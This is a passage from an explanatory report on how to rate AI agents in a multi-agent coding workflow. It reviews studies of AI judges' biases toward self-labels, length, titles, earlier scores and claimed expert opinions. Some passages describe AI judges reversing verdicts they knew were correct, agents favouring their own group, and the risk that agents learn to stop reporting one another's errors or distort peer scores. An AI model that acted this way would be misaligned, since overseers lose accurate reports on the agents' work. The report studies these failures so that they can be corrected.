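Telling a model that it had written the code, while leaving the code in the user's message, typically changed its average risk score by less than half a point out of ten. The position of the code had the largest effect when the model really had written it. The 99 per cent figure didn't fall at all when another model's code was in the same position. If a company uses another model's code to test how well its coding model checks its own work, the results may therefore look better than the model's performance in daily use. More reasoning didn't reliably help, but moving the code into a new conversation avoids the problem.

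A second experiment seems to contradict the finding about labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences, no model could recognise its own writing style.

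Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher than those of others. Much of this gap was deserved. Kimi K2.6 had the largest, at 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and dropped two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, the average preference for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

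The bias returned when selections were labeled. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was called "your own selection" than when it was called the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. In a repeat with research proposals, labeling work as the judge's own raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7 per cent of the distance from 1 to 7. Khullar and colleagues' result does not rule out a label effect of half a point out of ten, or 5 per cent, which is nearly as large. A label can also sway judgments of stories more easily than judgments of security holes. For the invoice coder, the greater danger is probably a follow-up question in the same conversation. If the company also asks for scores on vaguer qualities such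 as elegance, it should remove the labels as well.

### Agents rating one another

The best evidence for peer rating comes from *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models answered the same questions and scored one another's answers, presented without names and in random order. On 264 questions about common misconceptions, the average score a model received from its peers correlated with its accuracy at .904, compared with .538 for the scores models gave themselves. On mathematics problems, the correlation for peer scores was .873.

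With only 12 models, the correlation for self-scores could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .85. The comparison would also favour peers even if no model were biased towards itself, because each peer score averages 11 judges, while each self-score comes from one. A model that is generally severe or generous will therefore score itself too low or too high. A fairer test would compare self-scores with a single peer's scores, after correcting both for severity.

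Any two of these judges agreed at .609 on average when they scored answers to questions the models had written themselves, compared with .37 for human peers. Agreement was easier for the judges because they all scored the same answers by the same rubric, whereas human peers each see different parts of a colleague's work. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional figure of about .80 for pairs of people who watch the same worker at the same time.

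An agent inside a workflow also has a history with those it rates. Greguras and colleagues found that human team members tended to reciprocate one another's scores on interpersonal qualities. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied something similar in 18 models. For ten rounds, agents in two arbitrary groups divided points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. They then made further divisions in which they could also keep points for themselves.

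The group names alone moved about 2 points out of 10 towards an agent's own group. The history of earlier rounds added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The favouritism almost disappeared when Chen replaced the history with one in which both groups had been fair, and it reversed when the replacement history showed each group favouring the other. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly after real rounds, although Astra responded strongly to an invented history of sharply divided groups.

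These agents were sharing points and had no work to judge, so the result is weak evidence about ratings. If it applies to them, putting the coder and reviewer on the same named team should matter less than letting them read how they have treated each other. Peers may also deliberately distort their scores to look better, and none of these experiments was designed to detect that.

### Adding more raters

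With people, the standard remedy for unreliable ratings is to use more raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single peer's ratings have a reliability of .37, averaging the ratings of three peers raises it to .64, and averaging five raises it to .75. Two peers are slightly more reliable than one supervisor at the older estimate of .50, but it takes four to match the newer estimate of .65. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and it counts everything the raters have in common as accurate.

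AI judges have a lot in common. If the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, the σ²/n in the earlier formula for averaged scores becomes

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The company cannot reduce the random part of the error below ρσ² by adding judges. When ρ = .7, five judges reduce it only as much as about 1.3 independent judges would.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation by repeatedly asking the same model which of two answers was better. On a deliberately tricky set of questions, ρ was between .94 and .97 for the Qwen3 models and between .66 and .71 for the MiniMax models. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five independent judges would be right 84 per cent of the time, but with ρ = .7 the paper's formula for correlated votes gives only 71 per cent. On the paper's data, this formula was typically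 off by less than one percentage point, while assuming independence was off by eight or nine.

Mixing different models didn't make the votes independent either. Choosing a better judge helped far more than adding votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46 per cent of the tricky questions with one vote and 48 per cent with five, while GLM-5.1 was right on 90 per cent with one vote.

Judges can also talk to one another before they decide. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a judge compare two answers and then argue with a critic that was encouraged to disagree. The study measured bias by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. Alone, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B kept its verdict 77 per cent of the time when the order changed. This fell to 62 per cent after one round with GPT-4o-mini as critic,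 and was 64 per cent after three. When the change was to pad one answer with extra words, the rate fell from 74 to 61 per cent after the first round.

One likely reason is that the change also affected the critic, so its objections could reinforce the judge's mistake. However, the measure counts every changed verdict, and arguing with a contrary critic may also make verdicts more random. The models are also old by now. It worked better to have several judges give separate verdicts and another model read them all before writing its own.

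Yang, Hou and Yang found that a weak judge became more accurate after debating a strong one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by about 24 points to 89.7 per cent after it debated GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 did at least as well alone, so using it without the debate would have worked just as well. Their software also kept no record of replies it failed to read correctly, and these may account for some of the rise.

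### A rater for the invoice team

For routine scores, I would start with one strong AI judge that runs on a different model from the agents and reads the trace in a new conversation. It can read everything, it costs little, and it didn't do any of the work. Using the same judge for every job also prevents differences in severity between judges from changing the agents' ranking. A second judge is worth paying for if its mistakes differ from the first judge's, which the company can check on old jobs with known right answers.

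The reviewer is a good source of feedback on the coder because it knows things an outside judge could miss, such as how quickly the coder understood the currency fault. But it is poorly placed to decide which of the two to keep, because it shares responsibility for any fault that gets through. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that it may blame the coder for a failure it would excuse in itself.

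Self-ratings are more useful as information than as scores. The coder may be the only agent that can explain why it skipped a test, and if it admits a mistake, that is useful even if the rest of its account is too favorable. I wouldn't let the planner's opinion of its own work affect its score at all, because the planner also writes the report that the company reads first.

Human overseers are slow and may disagree with each other. Their time is best spent on a random sample of jobs, with two people scoring the same trace separately before they discuss it. Where their scores differ, the company can ask what each of them noticed. They may have valued different things. If one cares most about missed duplicates and the other about false alarms that delay payments, the company has to decide how to weigh these errors before it can tell whether the AI judge is right.

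## Deciding what the rater sees

Once the company has picked a rater, it has to decide what that rater reads. Two raters may score the same work differently just because one read the planner's report and the other read the trace.

### Visibility in human workplaces

People draw conclusions about colleagues just from seeing them around. Elsbach, Cable and Sherman (2010), in *How passive ‘face time’ affects perceptions of employees*, studied the effect of being seen at work without interacting with the observer. Their qualitative study of office professionals suggested that observers consider people they see during normal hours dependable, and people they see outside those hours committed. An experiment supported this and suggested that observers make these judgements unintentionally and unknowingly. If so, telling a rater to be fair may not help much. Elsbach and Cable (2012), in *Why Showing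 Your Face at Work Matters*, warned managers that working from home can hurt an employee's evaluations.

*Does Working from Home Work?*, by Bloom, Liang and colleagues, reports a trial that tested this with real promotions at the Chinese travel agency Ctrip. Of 249 call-centre employees who volunteered to work from home, a lottery based on birthdays assigned about half to do so for four of their five weekly shifts, for nine months. The home workers' performance rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the office group, and those who took orders by phone handled about 13 per cent more calls. But home workers were less likely to be promoted than office workers who performed equally well, even though Ctrip logged every call and based about half of their pay on such figures.

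Visibility is only one possible explanation. Team leaders always worked in the office, so some home workers may not have wanted the job. Home workers also had less contact with their supervisors and may have learned less about leading a team.

The company ran a second trial in 2021 and 2022, with two days a week at home, and found no penalty in promotions or performance reviews over the next two years. Managers saw the home workers three days a week instead of one, which may have been enough to prevent a penalty. The pandemic had also given managers practice in judging people they rarely met. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which change mattered.

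Neil MacLaren and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who spoke for longer in small groups were more likely to emerge as leaders, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender. A rater could easily mistake looking like a leader for contributing more.

Getting credit for preventing a problem is especially hard because success leaves nothing to see. In their 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Nelson Repenning and John Sterman argued that managers see extra hours of production immediately, while the benefits of improving a process arrive late and are hard to trace to anyone. People who rescue a troubled project can therefore look more valuable than those who prevent the trouble.

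### Predictions for the invoice team

If raters of AI agents behave the same way, they will probably give the planner too much credit and the reviewer too little, especially when the reviewer checks the code thoroughly and finds nothing. The trace may then contain only a word of approval, just as it might if the reviewer had barely read the code.

The reviewer could also prevent faults without reporting them. Suppose the coder handles currencies correctly from the start because the reviewer always tests them. The reviewer has improved the program, but no message shows it. Only a comparison with runs that lack a reviewer would reveal the improvement.

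The claim that raters undervalue this kind of silent checking in agent teams is only a prediction. Unlike a manager who can notice which employees stay late, an AI judge mostly sees an agent as text, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on whether judges reward longer answers.

### Length bias in AI judges

Older AI judges often prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four AI judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons with a clear winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the models rewrite each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57 per cent of the time.

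This doesn't prove that the judges rewarded length itself, because a longer summary can hold more facts. A better test adds words without adding information. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had already compared and used a model to lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one. After the change, 66 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 30.5 per cent for o4-mini and 11.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

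General accuracy didn't predict this weakness well. Before the rewriting, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each right on about 89 per cent of these pairs. Special training as a judge didn't reliably help either. Of the two models with such training, JudgeLM-7B flipped 59.1 per cent of its correct verdicts and Auto-J-13B flipped 73.8 per cent.

The newest judges seem to have the opposite bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in a pair were correct, but one was clearer. They padded either the better or the worse answer with redundant sentences and instructed every judge to ignore length.

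| Judge | Correct verdicts before padding | After padding the worse answer | After padding the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |

Padding an answer helps it when GPT-3.5 Turbo is the judge but hurts it with all five judges from 2026. A test that padded only the worse answer, as earlier tests often did, would have missed the newer judges' bias against padding. Some of the lost accuracy may not be due to bias, however. The better answers were better because they were clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a few of them may no longer have deserved to win.

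Judges can also tell useful length from filler. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers while most of the other judges preferred long ones. But when the shorter answer was an incomplete version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time.

Length bias depends heavily on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost none in 21 judges on a set of general chat questions. The largest value was only 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, one of the four judges that so often chose the longer summary. The paper warns against applying its result to other tasks. A company therefore can't assume that a judge that scores well on chat answers will treat long and short messages fairly when it reads a trace.

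A current judge probably won't give the planner extra credit just for padding its report. But the planner also decides what goes into the report, an advantage that none of these experiments tested because their judges read everything they had to compare. A judge that reads only the planner's report won't know about a check the planner left out, even if it ignores all the padding.

### Mentioning an error and making it

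Showing a judge more messages can also hurt the agents that do the checking. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this happened in an experiment where a planner, a booking agent and an advisor planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition, while in the other each agent received everything the other two wrote.

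An AI judge compared eight of the team's messages with six facts about the trip and flagged any contradictions. It flagged 28.9 per cent of these comparisons when the agents worked separately and 55.4 per cent when they shared messages. The booking agent's mistake seemed to have spread to the rest of the team, as Rodrigues had concluded from a similar result in an earlier version of the study.

Many of the flagged messages were useful, though. If the planner writes that the booking is for Lisbon but the customer asked for Barcelona, it mentions the wrong city only to point out the mistake. The judge had instructions to flag anything incompatible with the facts, so it counted such warnings as errors.

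Rodrigues had three judges from different companies reread 1,832 saved messages. For each fact, they recorded whether the message asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed it to another source, asserted the right value or didn't address the fact. The original judge had in effect measured how often messages mentioned a wrong value:

mention rate = asserted rate + attributed rate.

When agents shared messages, the mention rate rose by 0.1996, the sum of a 0.0208 fall in the asserted rate and a 0.2204 rise in the attributed rate. The whole increase therefore came from agents reporting a wrong value as someone else's. The planner and advisor wrote 50 of the scored messages in this condition. According to the judges, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source, one gave the right city and none asserted the wrong one.

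The original score could be badly misleading. The planner and advisor wrote five of every eight scored messages, and the wrong city made two of the six facts wrong, the destination and the airport. If all their messages mentioned both errors, the mention rate would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. These two agents added 0.204, so they came close to the worst possible score on these facts because they reported the conflict almost every time.

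This result has weaknesses. The re-score uses only ten trials with shared messages, all the labels come from AI judges, and no human has checked them yet. The agents also had instructions to point out discrepancies, which encourages reporting.

In 40 newer trials per condition, the result depended on how Rodrigues combined two Claude judges' verdicts. The asserted rate fell by 0.0505 if both judges had to agree that an agent had asserted an error, but rose by 0.0161 if one judge's verdict was enough. So a few agents may have adopted the mistake. Mentions rose under either rule, and they still rose when Rodrigues removed the instructions to report conflicts.

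The gap between the two measures was even larger when the agents were Claude Opus 5.5. According to an Opus judge, sharing messages cut the asserted rate from 15.6 to 1.8 per cent and raised the mention rate from 34.5 to 57.3 per cent. A company that relied on mentions would have concluded that sharing messages made the team worse, even though its agents were asserting far fewer errors.

The invoice reviewer faces the same danger. Its message has to describe the fault, for example that the program treats 100 euros and 100 dollars as the same amount. A judge that flags every false statement would mark down both the coder that made the mistake and the reviewer that caught it. A reviewer that said nothing would get a better score, and if the company used these scores in training, its agents could learn not to report one another's errors.

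Having the judge label each error as asserted or attributed is a cheap remedy. It takes one call per message, the same as looking only for contradictions, and Rodrigues's main re-score cost $2.71. That re-score was possible only because the messages still existed. The runs behind the first version of the study had saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them.

### What a full trace adds

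A list of everything the agents wrote can leave out what they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters using TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Human experts identified the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. An AI model then tried to identify both when given different parts of the record.

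| What the model could read | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace without what each agent read | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full trace added 12 or 13 percentage points to each measure. The relative gain in accuracy was larger for finding the step, at about 75%. If the coder ignores currencies, for example, a rater who sees only the coder's output can't tell whether the planner forgot to mention them or the coder overlooked the instruction.

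Even with the full trace, the model misidentified the faulty component in a third of cases and the faulty step in more than two thirds. Being able to rerun parts of the workflow raised accuracy on steps slightly, to 33 per cent. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some mistakes were harder to find because their effects appeared late. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, the model found the right step in 52 per cent of cases when the mistake came in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it came in the first third. Early mistakes often concerned how the orchestrator had divided the task. A judge that looks for the mistake near the visible breakdown could therefore blame later agents for a planner's error.

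TraceElephant also counts a checker as at fault when it misses a mistake it was responsible for catching. That is reasonable when the company wants to know where the team could still have prevented the failure. But it can make the checker look worse than it is if the company reads traces only after failures. Suppose the coder makes 50 mistakes and the reviewer catches 45 of them. The company investigates the five jobs that failed and sees only the five mistakes the reviewer missed. To judge the reviewer fairly, the company must also read some traces of jobs that went well.

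### Choosing the evidence

The company has four main options for what to show a rater. The last column lists the agent in the invoice team that each option is most likely to favour. These are predictions, except where the experiments above support them.

| Evidence | What the rater misses | Cost | Likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished program | Who did what, and which faults the team repaired | Low | Coder |
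| Agents' own summaries | Anything the writers leave out | Low | Planner |
| Full trace | Effects that no message records, and short messages among long ones | High | Agents that write a lot |
| Random excerpts | Links between a fault, its discovery and its repair | Medium | Agents that send many messages |

A rater can tell from the finished program whether the team succeeded, but can learn very little from it about who deserves the credit. The rater may still give most of the credit to the coder, because the code is what the customer receives.

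Summaries save time, but they let the planner choose the evidence about its own work. Even a truthful report that the team "fixed a currency problem" leaves the rater to guess who found it. Separate summaries from all three agents would help if the rater can check them against the trace.

Full traces take people a long time to read. If a job has 20 steps and one agent writes 500 words at each step, the outputs come to 10,000 words, or about 40 minutes of reading. If each agent rereads all the earlier messages before it writes, a record of what the agents read adds 95,000 words. Most of that is repetition, so software can store each message once and note which agents had seen it by each step.

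Having an AI judge a trace would probably cost far less than 40 minutes of an employee's time. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgements with the 2026 models. Each judgement covered only two short answers, so a trace, which is longer, would cost more.

Random excerpts reduce the reading but can separate messages that make sense only together. If a rater sees a random ten of the 40 messages in a trace, the chance of seeing the reviewer's report of a fault is 25 per cent, but the chance of seeing both the report and the coder's faulty version is only about 6 per cent. For human overseers, reading complete traces from a random quarter of the jobs is better than reading excerpts from every job, because it takes about the same time and keeps the two messages together.

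The order of the evidence can also matter. When Zarei and colleagues swapped two summaries of similar length, the judge picked a different winner in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Disagreements between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 per cent when judges could call a tie and were asked to consider each quality separately before choosing. Lukassen and colleagues found much smaller order effects in the judges from 2026. Still, a company that shows each agent's work separately could vary which agent's work appears next to the task description.

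Knowing the right answer helps a judge find what went wrong. In TraceElephant, the model correctly identified the responsible component 66 per cent of the time when it knew the correct result and 59 per cent when it didn't. But knowing the result may also expose the judge to outcome bias. The company could withhold the result while the judge scores each decision, then reveal it only when the judge starts looking for the cause of a failure.

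For routine scoring, it makes sense to give the AI judge the full trace, including what each agent read, and to add the planner's report only after the judge has recorded its first scores. The company can then see whether the judge changes any scores after reading the report. If the planner's score goes up and nothing in the trace supports the change, the judge is probably giving the planner credit for how it presented the work.

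Even with this setup, the judge can't see a check that left no record. The company can ask the reviewer to write down what it tested, such as which pairs of currencies, even when it finds no fault. One line is enough if the trace also contains the tests, so that the judge can confirm that the reviewer ran them.

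## Showing or hiding roles, names and past ratings

A trace usually labels every message with the agent's name and role. It may also show which model the agent runs on and how earlier judges scored it. The company can remove most of these labels before anyone rates the work. That should reduce role bias, but some labels help a rater tell whether an agent did its job.

### How people judge roles and reputations

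In 1977, the psychologists Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz ran a quiz in which they randomly assigned people to ask or answer questions. Questioners wrote ten hard questions on subjects they chose, and contestants got about four right. Observers rated the questioners' general knowledge at 82 out of 100 and the contestants' at 49. The observers didn't allow enough for the roles, since only the questioners could stick to subjects they knew.

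*Warmth and Competence in Interpersonal Comparisons* (Terache, Demoulin and Yzerbyt) found the same effect among observers and contestants, but not among questioners. *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect* (Gibbins and Walker, 1996) suggested that contestants may praise the questioner out of modesty. But modesty can't explain the observers' ratings, and someone who oversees AI agents is in the observers' position.

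The invoice planner has some of a questioner's advantages. It decides what the job involves and sets tasks for the other agents, while the coder has to write a program that can visibly fail. If all three agents run on the same model, an overseer who concludes that the planner is the most capable would be making the same mistake as the observers.

People also give leaders a great deal of credit. In three experiments from 1985 by James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich, which *Leading questions* summarises, observers attributed an organisation's results to its leader more often when the results were extremely good or extremely bad. In 1987, Meindl and Ehrlich reported that 111 business students rated a company's results more favourably when a fact sheet credited its leadership instead of its employees, the market or regulation. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in *The Romance of Leadership*,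 failed to replicate the 1987 finding in four studies. They didn't retest the 1985 finding, so the claim that leaders get too much credit is better supported than the claim that crediting leaders makes results look better.

Raters rely on expectations most when they can't tell who did what. Madeline Heilman and Michelle Haynes showed this in 2005 with descriptions of successful work by a man and a woman. Participants rated the woman as less competent and less influential unless they had feedback on each person's performance. Heather Sarsons and colleagues reported a similar pattern among academic economists in 2021. Men's chances of tenure were similar whether they wrote papers alone or with others, while women's chances fell as the share of joint work rose.

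Reputation can also affect how people judge work. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get most of the credit for work they share with unknown ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew. In 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested the idea with a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. More than 20 per cent of reviewers recommended accepting it when they saw only the laureate's name, compared with fewer than 2 per cent when they saw only the other author's.

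### The same work under different labels

AI judges also score identical work differently when the label changes. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three AI judges to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, giving the source as Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or giving no source. Popov collected 152 scores for each combination of judge, document and filename, enough to distinguish even small effects from noise. Most effects averaged 0.2 points or less.

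The effects on some documents were much larger than those averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model. The same change lowered its score for a book extract by 0.56 points and for an article on chess by 0.49. Across all four documents, the average effect was only −0.10.

Popov then used 90 texts written by AI models to estimate how much of the variation in label effects was the same for every text. The share was about 64 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 63 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Because these are shares of variance, subtracting each label's average effect from the scores would shrink the typical label effect by only about 40 per cent for Sol and Argon, and 9 per cent for Sonnet. A fixed correction for the planner's title could therefore leave most of the bias in place.

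How a judge receives a document can reverse the effect of a label. When the filename was part of the prompt, the Claude label raised Sonnet's average score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened the document as a file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This comparison covers only one document and one judge, but it is a good reason to test a judge on traces in the form it will read in regular use.

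Older judges reacted much more strongly to labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of short stories, with an invented label on each story, then swapped the labels. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label than when the second story had it. The last column shows how often the judge mentioned education when explaining its choices between "educated" and "uneducated" writers.

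| Judge | "Human" over "AI" | "2025" over "1950" | "Educated" over "uneducated" | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 29 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 | 5.5% |

Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to catch this bias. Claude 3 Haiku's explanations never mentioned the dates that shifted its choices by 71 points. When the judges compared answers to factual questions, 46 per cent of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the writers' race, yet swapping the racial labels changed its choices by only 3 points. An overseer who searched the explanations for references to an agent's rank could miss most of the bias, and some of the references might not have affected the judge's choices.

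Labels of rank and reputation have also influenced AI reviewers of scientific papers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 conference papers, changing only the author's details. In 20 to 50 per cent of comparisons, an author with 100 publications at leading venues got a higher score than one with none, while the reverse was rare. Nearly all the models also favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate.

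Many of the ties hid a preference. A model gives every possible score a probability but prints only one. Suppose it gives a paper a 60 per cent chance of a 6 and a 40 per cent chance of a 7 under one author's name, and 70 and 30 per cent under another's. It prints a 6 both times, although its average scores are 6.4 and 6.3. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared strong and weak universities on accepted papers, Ministral 8B's printed scores tied 94 per cent of the time. Its average score was higher for the strong university in 69 per cent of comparisons and for the weak one in 27 per cent. Such a preference makes little difference to most scores, but it can decide a close case, such as whether the invoice coder clears the company's cut-off of 50.

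*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects when GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten published papers with invented author names. Papers from less prestigious universities scored about 1 per cent lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6 per cent lower when it acted as reviewer. Showing any name and university reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The papers were good enough for a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, where a small bias would do the most harm.

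These experiments used single documents, and all except Popov's used models that are now old. They still suggest that a company should worry about its human reviewers as well as its AI judge. The human reviewers who saw a laureate's name changed their recommendations far more than GPT-4o-mini did, although acceptance rates and quality scores aren't directly comparable.

### Titles inside the team

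A title can also change how agents treat one another. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent had the role "General Public", and the other had a title suggesting formal power (such as Judge), personal respect (such as Mentor) or expertise (such as Specialist). The researchers measured how often the General Public agent's choice matched the titled agent's first choice, both before the titled agent spoke and later in the conversation.

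With GPT-4o on one set of texts, agreement rose by only 2 or 3 percentage points by the fourth turn when the title suggested formal power, compared with 7 or 8 points when it suggested respect or expertise. Choi and colleagues conclude that formal power has less influence in both models they tested, but the figures for the other model, DeepSeek R1, don't clearly support this. Its agreement rose by about 8 to 12 points for every kind of title, although it started so high that differences had little room to show.

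The researchers also tested the effect of the title separately from that of the arguments. They took conversations between two public agents, changed only the second agent's label and asked both agents for their choices again. With GPT-4o, the first agent's opening choice had matched the second agent's in 91 per cent of the original conversations on the same set of texts. This fell to 54 per cent when the second agent was relabelled as a Judge and 65 per cent when it was relabelled as an Expert. Agents with titles were less likely to agree with what they had just read, and the public agents then moved slightly towards the titled agents' choices.

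So titled agents seem to win mainly because they hold their position while the others give way. They had no such influence when they rated both texts equally. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for DeepSeek R1, whose opening agreement fell less on one set of texts and did not clearly fall on the other.

This kind of influence differs from role bias in a rater because the title changes what the team does. If the title makes the planner harder to persuade, and the team adopts a better or worse plan as a result, the planner has earned that credit or blame. But the same influence is a good reason not to let the agents decide their own ratings by discussion. The planner's first proposal for dividing the credit might win simply because the planner won't change its position.

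A more specific prediction of role bias is that raters will give an orchestrator more credit than a subagent for identical output. For example, a rater would score the message about the currency fault higher if it carried the planner's name instead of the reviewer's. None of the experiments described here tested this by crediting the same message to an orchestrator and then to a subagent. They changed who was said to have written a document, or the titles of agents in a debate.

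The human research and the peer-review audits make the predicted effect plausible but give little indication of its size. Both labels belong to AI agents, so the gap in status is much narrower than between a Nobel laureate and a beginner. Popov's results suggest that the planner's name could raise the score of one message and lower that of another, so a test would need many messages. After a serious failure, showing the orchestrator's name might instead increase the blame it receives, as leaders are blamed more when a company's results are very bad.

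### Earlier scores and verdicts

A judge can also learn about an agent's reputation from a past score. For example, when the invoice coder revises its program, the trace may still contain the score for the first version. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight AI judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptable. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below 4. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

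Scores fell by an average of only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for summaries, stories and factual answers. That is mildly reassuring for the coder, but less so for the planner, which writes reports. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect. Because every earlier score was low, the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would make later judges more generous.

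In a further test, GPT-4.1 scored a single summary, and asking it to be careful didn't help. The earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points with the normal prompt, 0.63 points when the judge had to reason through each criterion, and 0.46 points when the prompt told it to disregard earlier scores. The same instruction did help GPT-4.1 sort messages from marketing campaigns into three compliance categories. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the instruction and by zero with it, give or take about 5 points.

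Anchoring could turn one unlucky score into a lasting reputation, much like Merton's Matthew effect. In the summary test, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. Suppose the coder's first score is 10 points too low by chance, and each later judge sees the coder's average so far and shifts their score towards it at that rate. After ten jobs, the coder's average would still be 2 points too low, compared with 1 point if the judges had seen no earlier scores.

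A judge that can check the facts for itself can still be swayed by a claim about an expert's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges full traces of agents' work and tools to inspect the resulting files, databases and code. They then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. Judges reversed up to 40 per cent of their correct verdicts in response to this false claim, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

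In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, then failed the run in deference to the supposed expert. A panel of AI models judged that in 67 to 75 per cent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had also reached the right conclusion and then deferred. These judges changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. That may be because harder cases take longer, but it suggests that telling a judge to investigate more isn't enough.

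In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, its judgments shifted much more when it was told that a fault existed than when it was asked to check for one. Confident claims had more effect than tentative ones, and claims attributed to an expert had more effect than those attributed to an earlier AI judge. When the company passes on a concern from an earlier review, "Check whether the program confuses currencies" is therefore safer than "An expert found that the program confuses currencies."

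Brown and colleagues also tried a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts. It cut harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent of the verdicts that had been right, but it also cut helpful reversals from 30 to 12 per cent of those that had been wrong. If p is the chance that the judge is right on its own, the instruction improves accuracy when

0.13p > 0.18(1 − p),

or when p is above about 0.58. Most judges worth using should be right more often than that. However, the calculation applies to claims that always contradict the judge, and the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of claim it had to resist.

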